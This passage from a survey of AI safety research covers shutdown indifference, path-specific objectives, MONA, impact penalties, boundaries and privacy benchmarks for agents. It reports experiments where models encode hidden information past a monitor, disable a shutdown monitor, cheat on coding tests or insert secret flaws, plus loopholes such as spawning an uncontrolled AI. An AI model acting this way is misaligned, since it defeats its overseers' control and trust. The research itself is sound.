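| 3. Make 10 paperclips | pressed | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would destroy the button, because that actually yields 9, while the other actions yield 0, 5 and 0. Under Taylor's objective, no single action is optimal. If the agent chooses action 1 or 4, the button stays unpressed, and the best action given an unpressed button is to make 10 paperclips. If it chooses action 2 or 3, the button is pressed, and the best action given a pressed button is to shut down immediately.

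The only solution is to randomize. Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips with probability p and otherwise shuts down at once, so that the button ends up pressed with probability p. Shutting down then scores 10p, and making paperclips scores 10(1 − p). The two scores are equal only when p is 1/2, so the agent chooses each option with equal probability.

This keeps the agent from touching the button, but it is a terrible plan. Each option scores 5 only because the formula treats the button's state as unrelated to which option the agent chooses. In reality, the agent shuts down when nobody has asked it to, and makes paperclips when doing so gets the button pressed. Both outcomes have a utility of 0, so the agent does worse than if it had pressed or destroyed the button.

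Letting the agent watch the button helps only a little. In a ten-step version, people press the button after the eighth paperclip, after which utility equals the number of steps the agent spends switched off. One solution is to shut down immediately with probability 4/9, and otherwise to make paperclips until the button is pressed. This policy's real expected utility is 10/9, compared with 9 for destroying the button on the first step.

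### Fixing the probabilities in advance

Stuart Armstrong suggests a simpler approach in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, which is to treat B as independent of the action. The agent takes a probability for each value b from its background evidence e and some default way of acting, and scores an action a by

$$\sum_b P(b\mid e)\;\mathbb{E}[U(C)\mid a,b,e].$$

The agent now always has a best single action. In the paperclip game, it makes 10 paperclips if the default probability of a press is below 1/2, and shuts down if it is higher. But this probability no longer has to match what actually happens. One reply to Armstrong points out that if the default is to act at random, and people never press the button on a randomly acting agent, then the real agent will be sure that nobody will press the button and won't check.

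A later reply describes a way to exploit Armstrong's formula. Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. An unpressed button would then imply a winning ticket, so the agent can count on winning in the part of the sum where the button is unpressed. The trick works because Armstrong's formula conditions on the state of the button. Taylor's formula instead intervenes to set the button, so the button's state gives no evidence about the lottery.

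Intervening causes other problems, which Taylor describes in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The agent plans as if people's attempts to press the button had no effect on whether it goes down. If it gives both states equal weight, it will bet at nearly even odds that the button will stay up, even while someone is pushing it. It also plans for the case where people push the button and nothing happens. They might then try to stop the agent with bombs, so even though the agent is indifferent to the button itself, it has a reason to interfere with them, perhaps by manipulating them.

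### Delicate state and control incentives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends Taylor's idea to agents that act over many steps. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Users' political beliefs are an example, since designers may be unable to say which beliefs are best, or may think it wrong to try. Another is the agent's own reward mechanism, which may no longer penalize tampering once the agent has tampered with it.

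The goal is to remove the agent's *instrumental control incentive* on the delicate state. Roughly, an agent has this incentive on a variable X if separate control of X would change how much utility it can get. More exactly, take an optimal policy π\*, and let X alone take the value it would have had under some other action a. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy, some such change makes a difference to expected utility:

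$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o],$$

where o is what the agent observes before acting.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test that needs only the causal graph. Whatever the probabilities, an agent can have an incentive to influence a variable X only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through X to its utility. A recommender rewarded for clicks has such a chain if its choice of posts affects users' opinions and those opinions affect clicks. The test concerns what an optimal agent would gain, which may differ from what a particular agent is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) therefore treats intention separately, in terms of why an agent chose its policy.

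A path-specific objective breaks the chain by a substitution:

1. Choose a default action.
2. Predict how the delicate state would develop if the agent took it.
3. Score each available action by the utility it would bring if the delicate state developed in that way.

A reply to *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, has an example that shows the effect. A site suggests five posts in turn, and users leave at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 50%. They click a first panda post with probability only 40%, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are:

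| | With the change in opinion | With opinions held at their original value |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary agent shows pandas, but the restricted agent shows cats because it gets no credit for clicks that depend on the new fondness for pandas.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to make the prediction in step 2. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designers trust. The designers could also assume a rule for how the delicate state changes on its own, or hold it at its present value. In each case, the prediction must not depend on the action being scored; otherwise the agent again has an incentive to influence the delicate state. Impact penalties, which also need a baseline, discourage change, whereas a path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to change the delicate state or to preserve it.

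As with path-specific fairness, data alone generally can't determine the required quantity. Beyond a single time step, even experiments can't determine it, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

### An ice cream and a recommender

In the first of two tests, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is so slow that it gives a reward of only 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state, which the restricted agent's objective treats as fixed at its present value. To judge the results, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also calculated a score that subtracts 11 for barging, but they didn't use it to train either agent.

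| Agent | Behavior | Reward | Reward with barging penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Restricted | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short way, since the person is already in the river. This seems reasonable, and it scores better than taking the long way anyway. But the restricted agent isn't careful either. If two long routes were equally good and one risked knocking the person into the river, its objective would give it no reason to choose the other.

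The second test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Twenty neural networks made recommendations, and every ten steps the best ones replaced the worst. The restricted versions ranked the networks by the scores they would have received if users' preferences had developed in the default way. They left users' loyalty unprotected, on the view that it is acceptable for a company to try to win loyalty by giving good service.

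Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and had no appreciable effect on loyalty. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they repeatedly show people the same topics.

So removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. But if the articles a person finds most interesting also happen to radicalize them, a recommender could radicalize its users without getting any credit for doing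 so. Stability seems hard to prove, although one bad case is enough to disprove it.

### When the protected state and the reward share information

Armstrong and Gorman think the problem is more fundamental than side effects. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game, and its objective is to get the new players to spend money. A newcomer who loses to a stronger player with a flashy, expensive sword may think the sword was decisive and buy one. To prevent this, the designers tell the AI to predict purchases as if the newcomer's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

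This works if the flashy sword is otherwise just like an ordinary sword. Whichever one the opponent carries, the newcomer learns the same thing about how to play, so with the ranking held fixed the AI expects them to buy the cheaper sword. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to it changes the newcomer's ranking *and* teaches them how to use a mace:

| Opponent's weapon | Newcomer's skill | Newcomer's ranking | Purchase |
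|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Original | Sword |
| Mace | Mace | Favors the mace | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Original | Never observed |

The AI has to predict the last row, but its data fit two explanations equally well. If people buy the mace because of their ranking, the AI should predict a sword, and the restriction works. If they buy it because of their new skill, the AI should predict a mace, and it will match newcomers with mace-wielding opponents exactly as before, because skill has become a proxy for ranking. More data might include a few real cases like the last row, but such people could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks, which leads the AI to base its approach to everyone on this one person.

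Two of the researchers who introduced control incentives agreed in the comments that an agent can influence something without having an incentive to control it, and said they had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. The reply was that this understates the danger, since the agent may learn to act *as if* it were deliberately manipulating the variable. That seems right for the mace. The graph test is valid for the graph it is applied to, but a learned model may represent the effect with a different arrow.

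Another reply suggests protecting skill as well as ranking. This would help, but each added variable leaves the AI less able to pursue its goal, and with enough of them it may as well choose opponents at random. Armstrong prefers to protect a random future event, which can't share information with anything the AI sees now. This resembles the proposal that a secret-keeping AI should protect only a random number, and it has the same drawback, because people's opinions are not random.

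### Training language models this way

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for later rewards, so an agent can learn to set up its own later success in ways nobody intended. In *MONA*, the closest large-scale relative of these objectives, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead reward each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. In effect, everything after the present step becomes the protected part of the world. They prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards.

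One of their experiments concerns a loan decision that must not depend on nationality. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The data were invented so that cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality pointed to it every time.

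With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not catch. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the finances more critically for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the same change made almost no difference, and the model did about as well as is possible without using nationality. MONA gave the model's first step no credit for a correct decision in the second, so training did not reward passing the information on.

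The protection depends on where the overseer's approval comes from. In another version, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and approved the first step if the resulting decision was correct. The model again encoded nationality, because its tone influenced the frozen copy too. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turned out. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies cases where approval depends partly on outcomes, and the guarantee may weaken until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

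MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. It probably rules out some very good strategies too, because an overseer who can't see why a move is good won't approve it. It would probably have ruled out the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and intended it for much more capable ones.

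Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies a similar idea to shutdown and other changes that people might make to an agent. The agent is able to refuse such a change at no cost, but its reward for each action is what it predicts it would have earned by refusing, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

$$R(s,a,\text{accept})=Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta.$$

Here s is the present situation and Q is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal. The agent could refuse a shutdown without losing any reward, so disabling the shutdown button would take time and gain nothing. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. In Taylor's game, this agent would make 10 paperclips and let people shut it down, with no need for a coin flip. The design requires that every way of blocking a shutdown, other than refusing, lowers the agent's expected reward at least a little.

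Hudson trained agents on such goals only in small grid worlds, but also gave three language models such a goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it noticed that they intended to do this. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when their goal was simply to pass, but only 1% of the time when they had the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat on about 92% of tasks, which is expected because the transformation removes only the motive to avoid shutdown.

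In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, using a reward that penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The models learned to choose at random between longer and shorter runs, and to pursue their goal well in whichever run they chose. Randomness spoiled the paperclip game, but it is deliberate here, because an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to give anything up to prolong a run. In an unfamiliar setting where the models could give something up to influence when they were shut down, the training roughly halved the probability that they did so.

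Researchers disagree about how much such methods reduce performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to shutdown require a large sacrifice, and that whether it is justified depends on how far AI systems really resist being shut down. Cullen and colleagues found no loss of performance in their tests with reinforcement learning. Their specially trained agents pursued their goals 11% to 18% more effectively than ordinary ones.

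## Limits on how much an AI may change the world

Path-specific objectives work only if designers can name the parts of the world that an agent should leave alone. A more ambitious idea is to limit an agent's total effect, so that even a badly chosen goal does little damage. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would then make a few more paperclips without taking over the steel industry.

The idea of limiting an AI's impact started as a limit on information. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Stuart Armstrong describes playing the chess computer Deep Blue. He can't predict its moves, but he knows it will win. In the same way, the goal of an unrestricted superintelligent AI would be the most important fact about the future. If an AI has little effect, though, learning that it exists shouldn't tell anyone much about what will happen.

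### Three measures of impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the objective

$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where u scores the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the penalty's weight. The task score has a maximum that is fairly easy to approach, while R can grow without limit, so the AI can't justify a huge impact by doing the task slightly better.

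The definition of R uses a thought experiment in which the AI's start signal travels through a wire that crosses an unstable gas. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X (not-X) is the event that the gas blocks the signal. Ideally, every possible later state of the world would be as probable given X as given ¬X. This is statistical independence, with X as the protected variable and the whole later world as the output.

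A limit on mutual information would be nearly useless here, because the designers want X to be almost certain. If X has a probability of 99.9%, its mutual information with anything else is at most about 0.011 bits, even if the AI takes over the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare the two sets of probabilities directly. They can't compare the probabilities of exact worlds, since every exact world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so they suggest several less detailed comparisons.

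One is to describe each world w by a list V_w of billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai:

$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure these facts. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the facts. But the formula is too weak because it takes only the largest single difference. Suppose the list has 1,000 yes-or-no facts, each as random as a coin flip if the AI stays off. If the AI forces half of them to "yes", every complete list of answers still has a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so R is practically zero. Armstrong's earlier post adds up the differences instead, which gives nearly the maximum possible value in this case.

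Another measure is the value of knowing X. It uses a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, broad enough to include whatever people might care about, and a large set ℱ of other facts:

$$R=\max_{u'\in\mathcal U,\;S\subset\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E(u'\mid S,X)-\mathbb E(u'\mid S,\neg X)\big|.$$

If R is small, someone with any of these utility functions gains little from learning whether the AI started, whatever selection S of the other facts they already know.

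The remaining measure is how much evidence it takes to detect the AI. If no record remains of someone who may have lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had little effect on today's world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives a random share of all the data about the world in, say, 50 years. They ask how large the share must be before the data are expected to favor X over ¬X, or the reverse, by a factor of more than 10. A tiny share would reveal an AI that had rebuilt the planet. Their formula sets R equal to the share needed, so subtracting R would reward an AI for being easy to detect. To work as a penalty, R must fall as the share rises.

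All these measures depend on what can be predicted. Otherwise every action would count as having a large impact, since a small movement of air can change later storms. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. The election result doesn't count as the AI's impact because the AI couldn't have foreseen it. A critic of Armstrong's post imagined someone who reads an AI's answer, sneezes, and so prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then destroys Florida to return the world to the course it would otherwise have taken. The reply was that the penalty compares the AI's own beliefs, which electrical activity in its circuits would hardly change. This reply works only if the AI can't trace the effects of a sneeze.

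### Letting the wanted effects through

An AI with no impact is useless. Designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this safe, because a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value of μ, since news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or later AI development.

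Their alternative is to exempt a chosen output from the penalty. If the AI sends a message O, the penalty compares P(V_w | X, O) with P(V_w | ¬X, O), so the message is the same in both cases. If the AI stays off, a random generator sends a message instead, which makes every message possible either way. The penalty then blocks every route of influence except the message, which can still be very dangerous.

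A narrower exemption covers an announcement of success. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, or a random device picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce success, so a world where the AI picked the best stock must resemble one where the device happened to pick it. The device picks the best stock one time in 1,000, so such worlds aren't especially strange, and the AI only makes them more likely.

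Two AIs can also have a large effect together that neither would have alone. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other supplies the vertical. Each plans as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and its own coordinate would make no difference. Similarly, the secret-keeping AI revealed a password bit through a message and a public coin flip, neither of which was informative alone. In the asteroid case the combined effect is intended, but the method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

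These exemptions are a form of declassification and have the same weakness, because specifying what may get through doesn't control what else gets through with it. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. People should be allowed to notice the new color. But if the designers exempt every consequence of the paint, they also exempt paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves and spread. People accept the first consequence but not the second because the second is bad, and low impact was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify what is bad.

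### Measuring lost options

Later researchers penalized changes in what an agent could still do. A simple version asks whether the agent can get back to a baseline state. But once it has broken one vase it can't get back, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing extra. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead average the loss over all possible states:

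$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s'_t,s)-\mathrm{reach}(s_t,s),\,0\big).$$

Here s_t is the present state, s′_t is the baseline state, and reach(x, s) ranges from 0 if the agent can't get from x to s to 1 if it is already there. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It couldn't exactly undo a push in either direction, but pushing the box into a corner ruled out more later states. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the simple version, but took a longer path that kept the box out of the corner under relative reachability.

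Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it isn't asked to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

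Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and its auxiliary goals are dusting vases, sweeping the floor and stacking boxes. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, invented numbers might give:

| Action | Task reward | Attainable: vases, floor, boxes | Total change | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight, breaking a vase | 1 | 0, 5, 6 | 9 | 0.70 |
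| Walk around the vase | 0.9 | 8, 6, 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Take over the building, then cross | 1 | 24, 18, 18 | 40 | −0.34 |

For the broken vase, the calculation is 1 − 0.67 × 9/20. The robot walks around the vase even though its task reward has no term for vases.

The auxiliary goals can be chosen at random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single random goal in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells change by simple rules. These results suggest that an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others.

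As the last row of the table shows, relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. An agent that disables its off switch keeps options that shutdown would have removed, so relative reachability doesn't penalize it. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, while the one with the full version of attainable utility preservation left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also prevent desirable changes.

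Both methods protect the wrong party's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own futures. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a resulting loophole, in which an agent that may not become more powerful can build a second AI that it doesn't control. The first agent's abilities stay the same while the second AI pursues the first agent's goal without restriction. Persuading a person to do the work has the same effect.

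### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, which is the most obvious choice, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either of the two options-based penalties took it off the belt to keep the customer from eating it.

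The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. Some agents therefore collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

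Measuring an AI's impact against what would happen if it did nothing also hides shared responsibility. If two AIs have the same job and each would take over if the other stopped, each can correctly calculate that its own work makes almost no difference.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase *on* the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall. The remedy is to simulate what would happen after the action and after inaction, assuming the agent does nothing from then on, and compare the two outcomes.

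Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so the penalty doesn't count any effect that the crash would also have caused, such as spilled coffee. The designers could use "keep following the road" instead, but then they need a different baseline for each task.

Naiff and Goel add that undoing an effect is sometimes right. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterward. Closing the door and putting the vase back both restore the earlier course of events, so we have to know what the task was for to tell which one is wanted.

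### Penalties for language-model agents

Calculating attainable rewards is impractical for an agent that works in ordinary software. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The agent proposes some actions, including a cautious one a₀, and takes the one with the highest

$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

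where U is the agent's own score for the action and qᵢ is overseer i's score.

They also adjust the weight automatically, so that designers choose a tolerable rate of harm α instead of guessing λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here ℓ_t is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the step size. With η at 0.3 and α at 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. So nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions near 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that this rate can't exceed α in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the cautious action is always harmless and the system finds out what harm it has done.

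In one test, an agent played a text game in which people had marked unethical choices. In the other, a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to put a flaw into its work.

| | Game: avoidable violations | Game: reward | Coding: flawed work accepted | Coding: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
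| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method controls the rate well, but in the coding test a strict target left the agent only slightly more useful than an agent that was always cautious. The penalty now measures how much the overseers' judgment of an action differs from their judgment of the cautious one, so it also penalizes actions they consider much better. The method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because the weight rises only after harm has occurred.

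*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a more direct penalty on language-model agents that did each other favors, some of which harmed an absent team. In cases designed as traps, the penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. One drawback was that the share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### Large harms with few traces, and the reverse

A measure of impact can miss serious harms. A reply to *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* points out that if the penalty looks only at the world in 50 years, an AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year reversing the effects. Checking at several dates would make this harder. But the same reply notes that the AI could simulate people without restriction. If simulated people can suffer, this could harm them enormously while having almost no effect outside the computer.

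A limit on change can also miss harm when the AI can't predict who will be hurt. Suppose an AI releases a poison that will kill 1,000 people out of 10 million, and it can't predict which ones. Each person's risk of death rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so if the limit uses a list of facts about individuals, the AI's predictions about those facts hardly change. The total number of deaths would reveal the harm, but only if someone included it in the list.

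Harmless acts can leave many traces. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If change is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison, so the measure has to give more weight to what people care about. Naiff and Goel still think such a measure is easier to specify than human values, since Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a big change.

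Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure harm by how much value is lost instead of how much the world changes. They compare the world with an AI to a world with no AI deployed and to a very simple course of events that is statistically independent of what people want, such as a random arrangement of matter at each moment. If the world with no AI is worth 100 and the independent one is worth 0, an AI that leaves a world worth 40 has undone 60% of the benefits that people had built up or already enjoyed. The definition uses independence to describe the disaster rather than the goal. It treats a broken vase as far less harmful than a ruined planet, but it is meant for analyzing risk and can't replace a specification of what people value.

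Impact measures may be more useful as alarms. Arbital suggests having the AI list the largest expected effects of a plan so that people can approve or reject them. People would then judge which effects are bad, and the measure would only have to detect the large ones.

### Boundaries around people and other systems

Andrew Critch proposes protecting the boundaries of particular living systems, such as a person, a cell or a country. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the world at each time t into four parts. For a person, they might be:

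- V, the inside (Critch's "viscera"), such as thoughts and organs
- A, the active boundary, such as speech and movement
- P, the passive boundary, such as the eyes and ears
- E, the environment, which is everything else

Two quantities measure what crosses without going through the proper channel:

$$\text{infiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{exfiltration}=\operatorname{Agg}_t\, I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});V_t\mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

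Agg combines the values over time, such as by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is influence that enters without passing through the passive boundary, such as an electrode directly altering a person's brain. Words that the person hears don't count. Exfiltration is information that leaves without passing through the active boundary. For example, a scanner that copies a yes-or-no thought the person never expresses could increase exfiltration by as much as 1 bit.

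Critch suspects that such limits could be a basis for agreement among very different parties, because they are defined by information and causation instead of anyone's tastes. Scott Garrabrant liked the proposal but doubts that boundaries divide neatly into parts controlled by one side or the other, since some parts may seem to be controlled by both or by neither.

The measures also don't match what people usually mean by respecting someone. A swindler can ruin a person without any infiltration, because lies enter through the senses, while a surgeon has to cut through the boundary to help. Critch responds to the surgery problem with the example of two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He argues that crossing a boundary isn't a violation if it follows the organism's own way of making decisions. This makes consent an exception, but a swindler can also obtain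 consent.

Another objection is that a history of what happened doesn't settle what would happen under an intervention. If nobody ever tries the front door of a house, the outside world affects the inside only through the letterbox, so infiltration is zero whether or not the door is locked. Sending a burglar to the door would reveal whether it is locked. Zero infiltration therefore doesn't show that the boundary would hold, although positive infiltration does show a direct influence, because the four parts together describe the whole world.

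Critch's formulas use probabilities over many possible histories, and some of those histories could include burglars. But someone has to decide which situations to include and how likely they are. The alternative is to define a boundary by interventions, which means changing the environment in various ways and checking that the inside responds only through the passive boundary. That requires a causal model of the world, and someone still has to choose which attacks the boundary should withstand.

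## The view that context decides which flows are appropriate

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, relies on social norms to determine which flows of information are acceptable, whereas Critch hoped to define limits without relying on anyone's tastes. Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used the theory to argue that surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public places.

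On this view, no fact is secret in itself. People tell their doctors things they would hide from colleagues, and tenants give landlords details of their finances. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, therefore defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, with no presumption that less flow is better. When people talk about trading privacy for security or convenience, they usually mean that some information has to flow. Nissenbaum thinks this is not a trade if the flow is appropriate, because such a flow does not reduce privacy.

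### One diagnosis, several recipients

Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "under a warrant". Changing any of the five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, a street camera records only what a passer-by could see, but people on the street can't see who is watching them.

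Suppose a patient has depression. Most people would probably judge the following flows as shown, though customs and laws differ between countries:

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Treating doctor | In confidence, to get treatment | Yes |
| Doctor | Patient's employer | Without the patient's knowledge | No |
| Doctor | Insurer | To pay for the treatment | Yes |
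| Doctor | Insurer | To set the price of the patient's life insurance, without consent | No |

A fixed label would either keep the diagnosis from the doctor, if it said "secret", or let the employer learn it, if it said "public". A label that listed the permitted recipients would get the first three rows right but not the fourth, because the insurer is on the list and only the terms have changed. An insurer that already has the diagnosis for one purpose could reuse it for the other. Anupam Datta, who helped formalize the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth feature, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company that isn't allowed to receive certain data can sometimes buy the company that holds it.

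Nissenbaum thinks the decision whether to let employers see patients' diagnoses should take into account the purpose of medicine, and not just weigh the large gain an employer could make by hiring only healthy people against the harm to patients. Patients who fear that a diagnosis will reach their employer may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can justify sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

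### Sharing part of a file

An AI assistant with access to someone's email and calendar has to make such judgments constantly, often about different parts of one file. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send their manager a quick update on what is left to do. The to-do list includes a client presentation, some invoices, a therapy session, a prescription and a rent dispute. The agent should mention the first two and leave out the rest. If the update were for a friend helping with the rent dispute, the agent should mention the dispute and probably leave out the invoices.

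Noninterference captures part of this, since the message to Nora should stay the same whatever the private items are. But someone first has to decide which items are private *with respect to Nora*. The agent also has to send a useful message, so it can't just stay silent.

### Three tests of AI agents

Goel and Gurevych built AgentCIBench, which has 117 scenarios of this kind in a simulated workspace with six apps. Each scenario lists what the agent's output must include and what it must leave out. An AI model wrote the scenarios by varying hand-written examples, and an automatic search kept those in which other agents did the task but also leaked items they should have left out. Goel and Gurevych checked a sample for plausibility and acknowledge that the judgments may not hold in every culture or organization.

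AgentCIScope, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), has 936 tasks across 11 applications, such as Gmail and Slack, and a more elaborate way of deciding what is appropriate. A language model proposed facts to protect for each task, choosing from 39 types. It then judged each fact in the role of three people: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one mostly unconcerned. A fact counted as protected only if all three objected to its disclosure. An automatic check then compared the judgments with the text of a privacy law or policy. A human annotator reviewed 157 protected facts and agreed with the model on 94.3% of them. One disagreement was about telling hotel staff a guest's personal preferences, which the annotator thought could lead to better service.

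In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) tested agents on PrivacyBench, a set of 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and events arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a list of people who may know it. The agent never sees this list and has to infer it from the situation. Google's Gemini models wrote the stories and the lists and judged the results.

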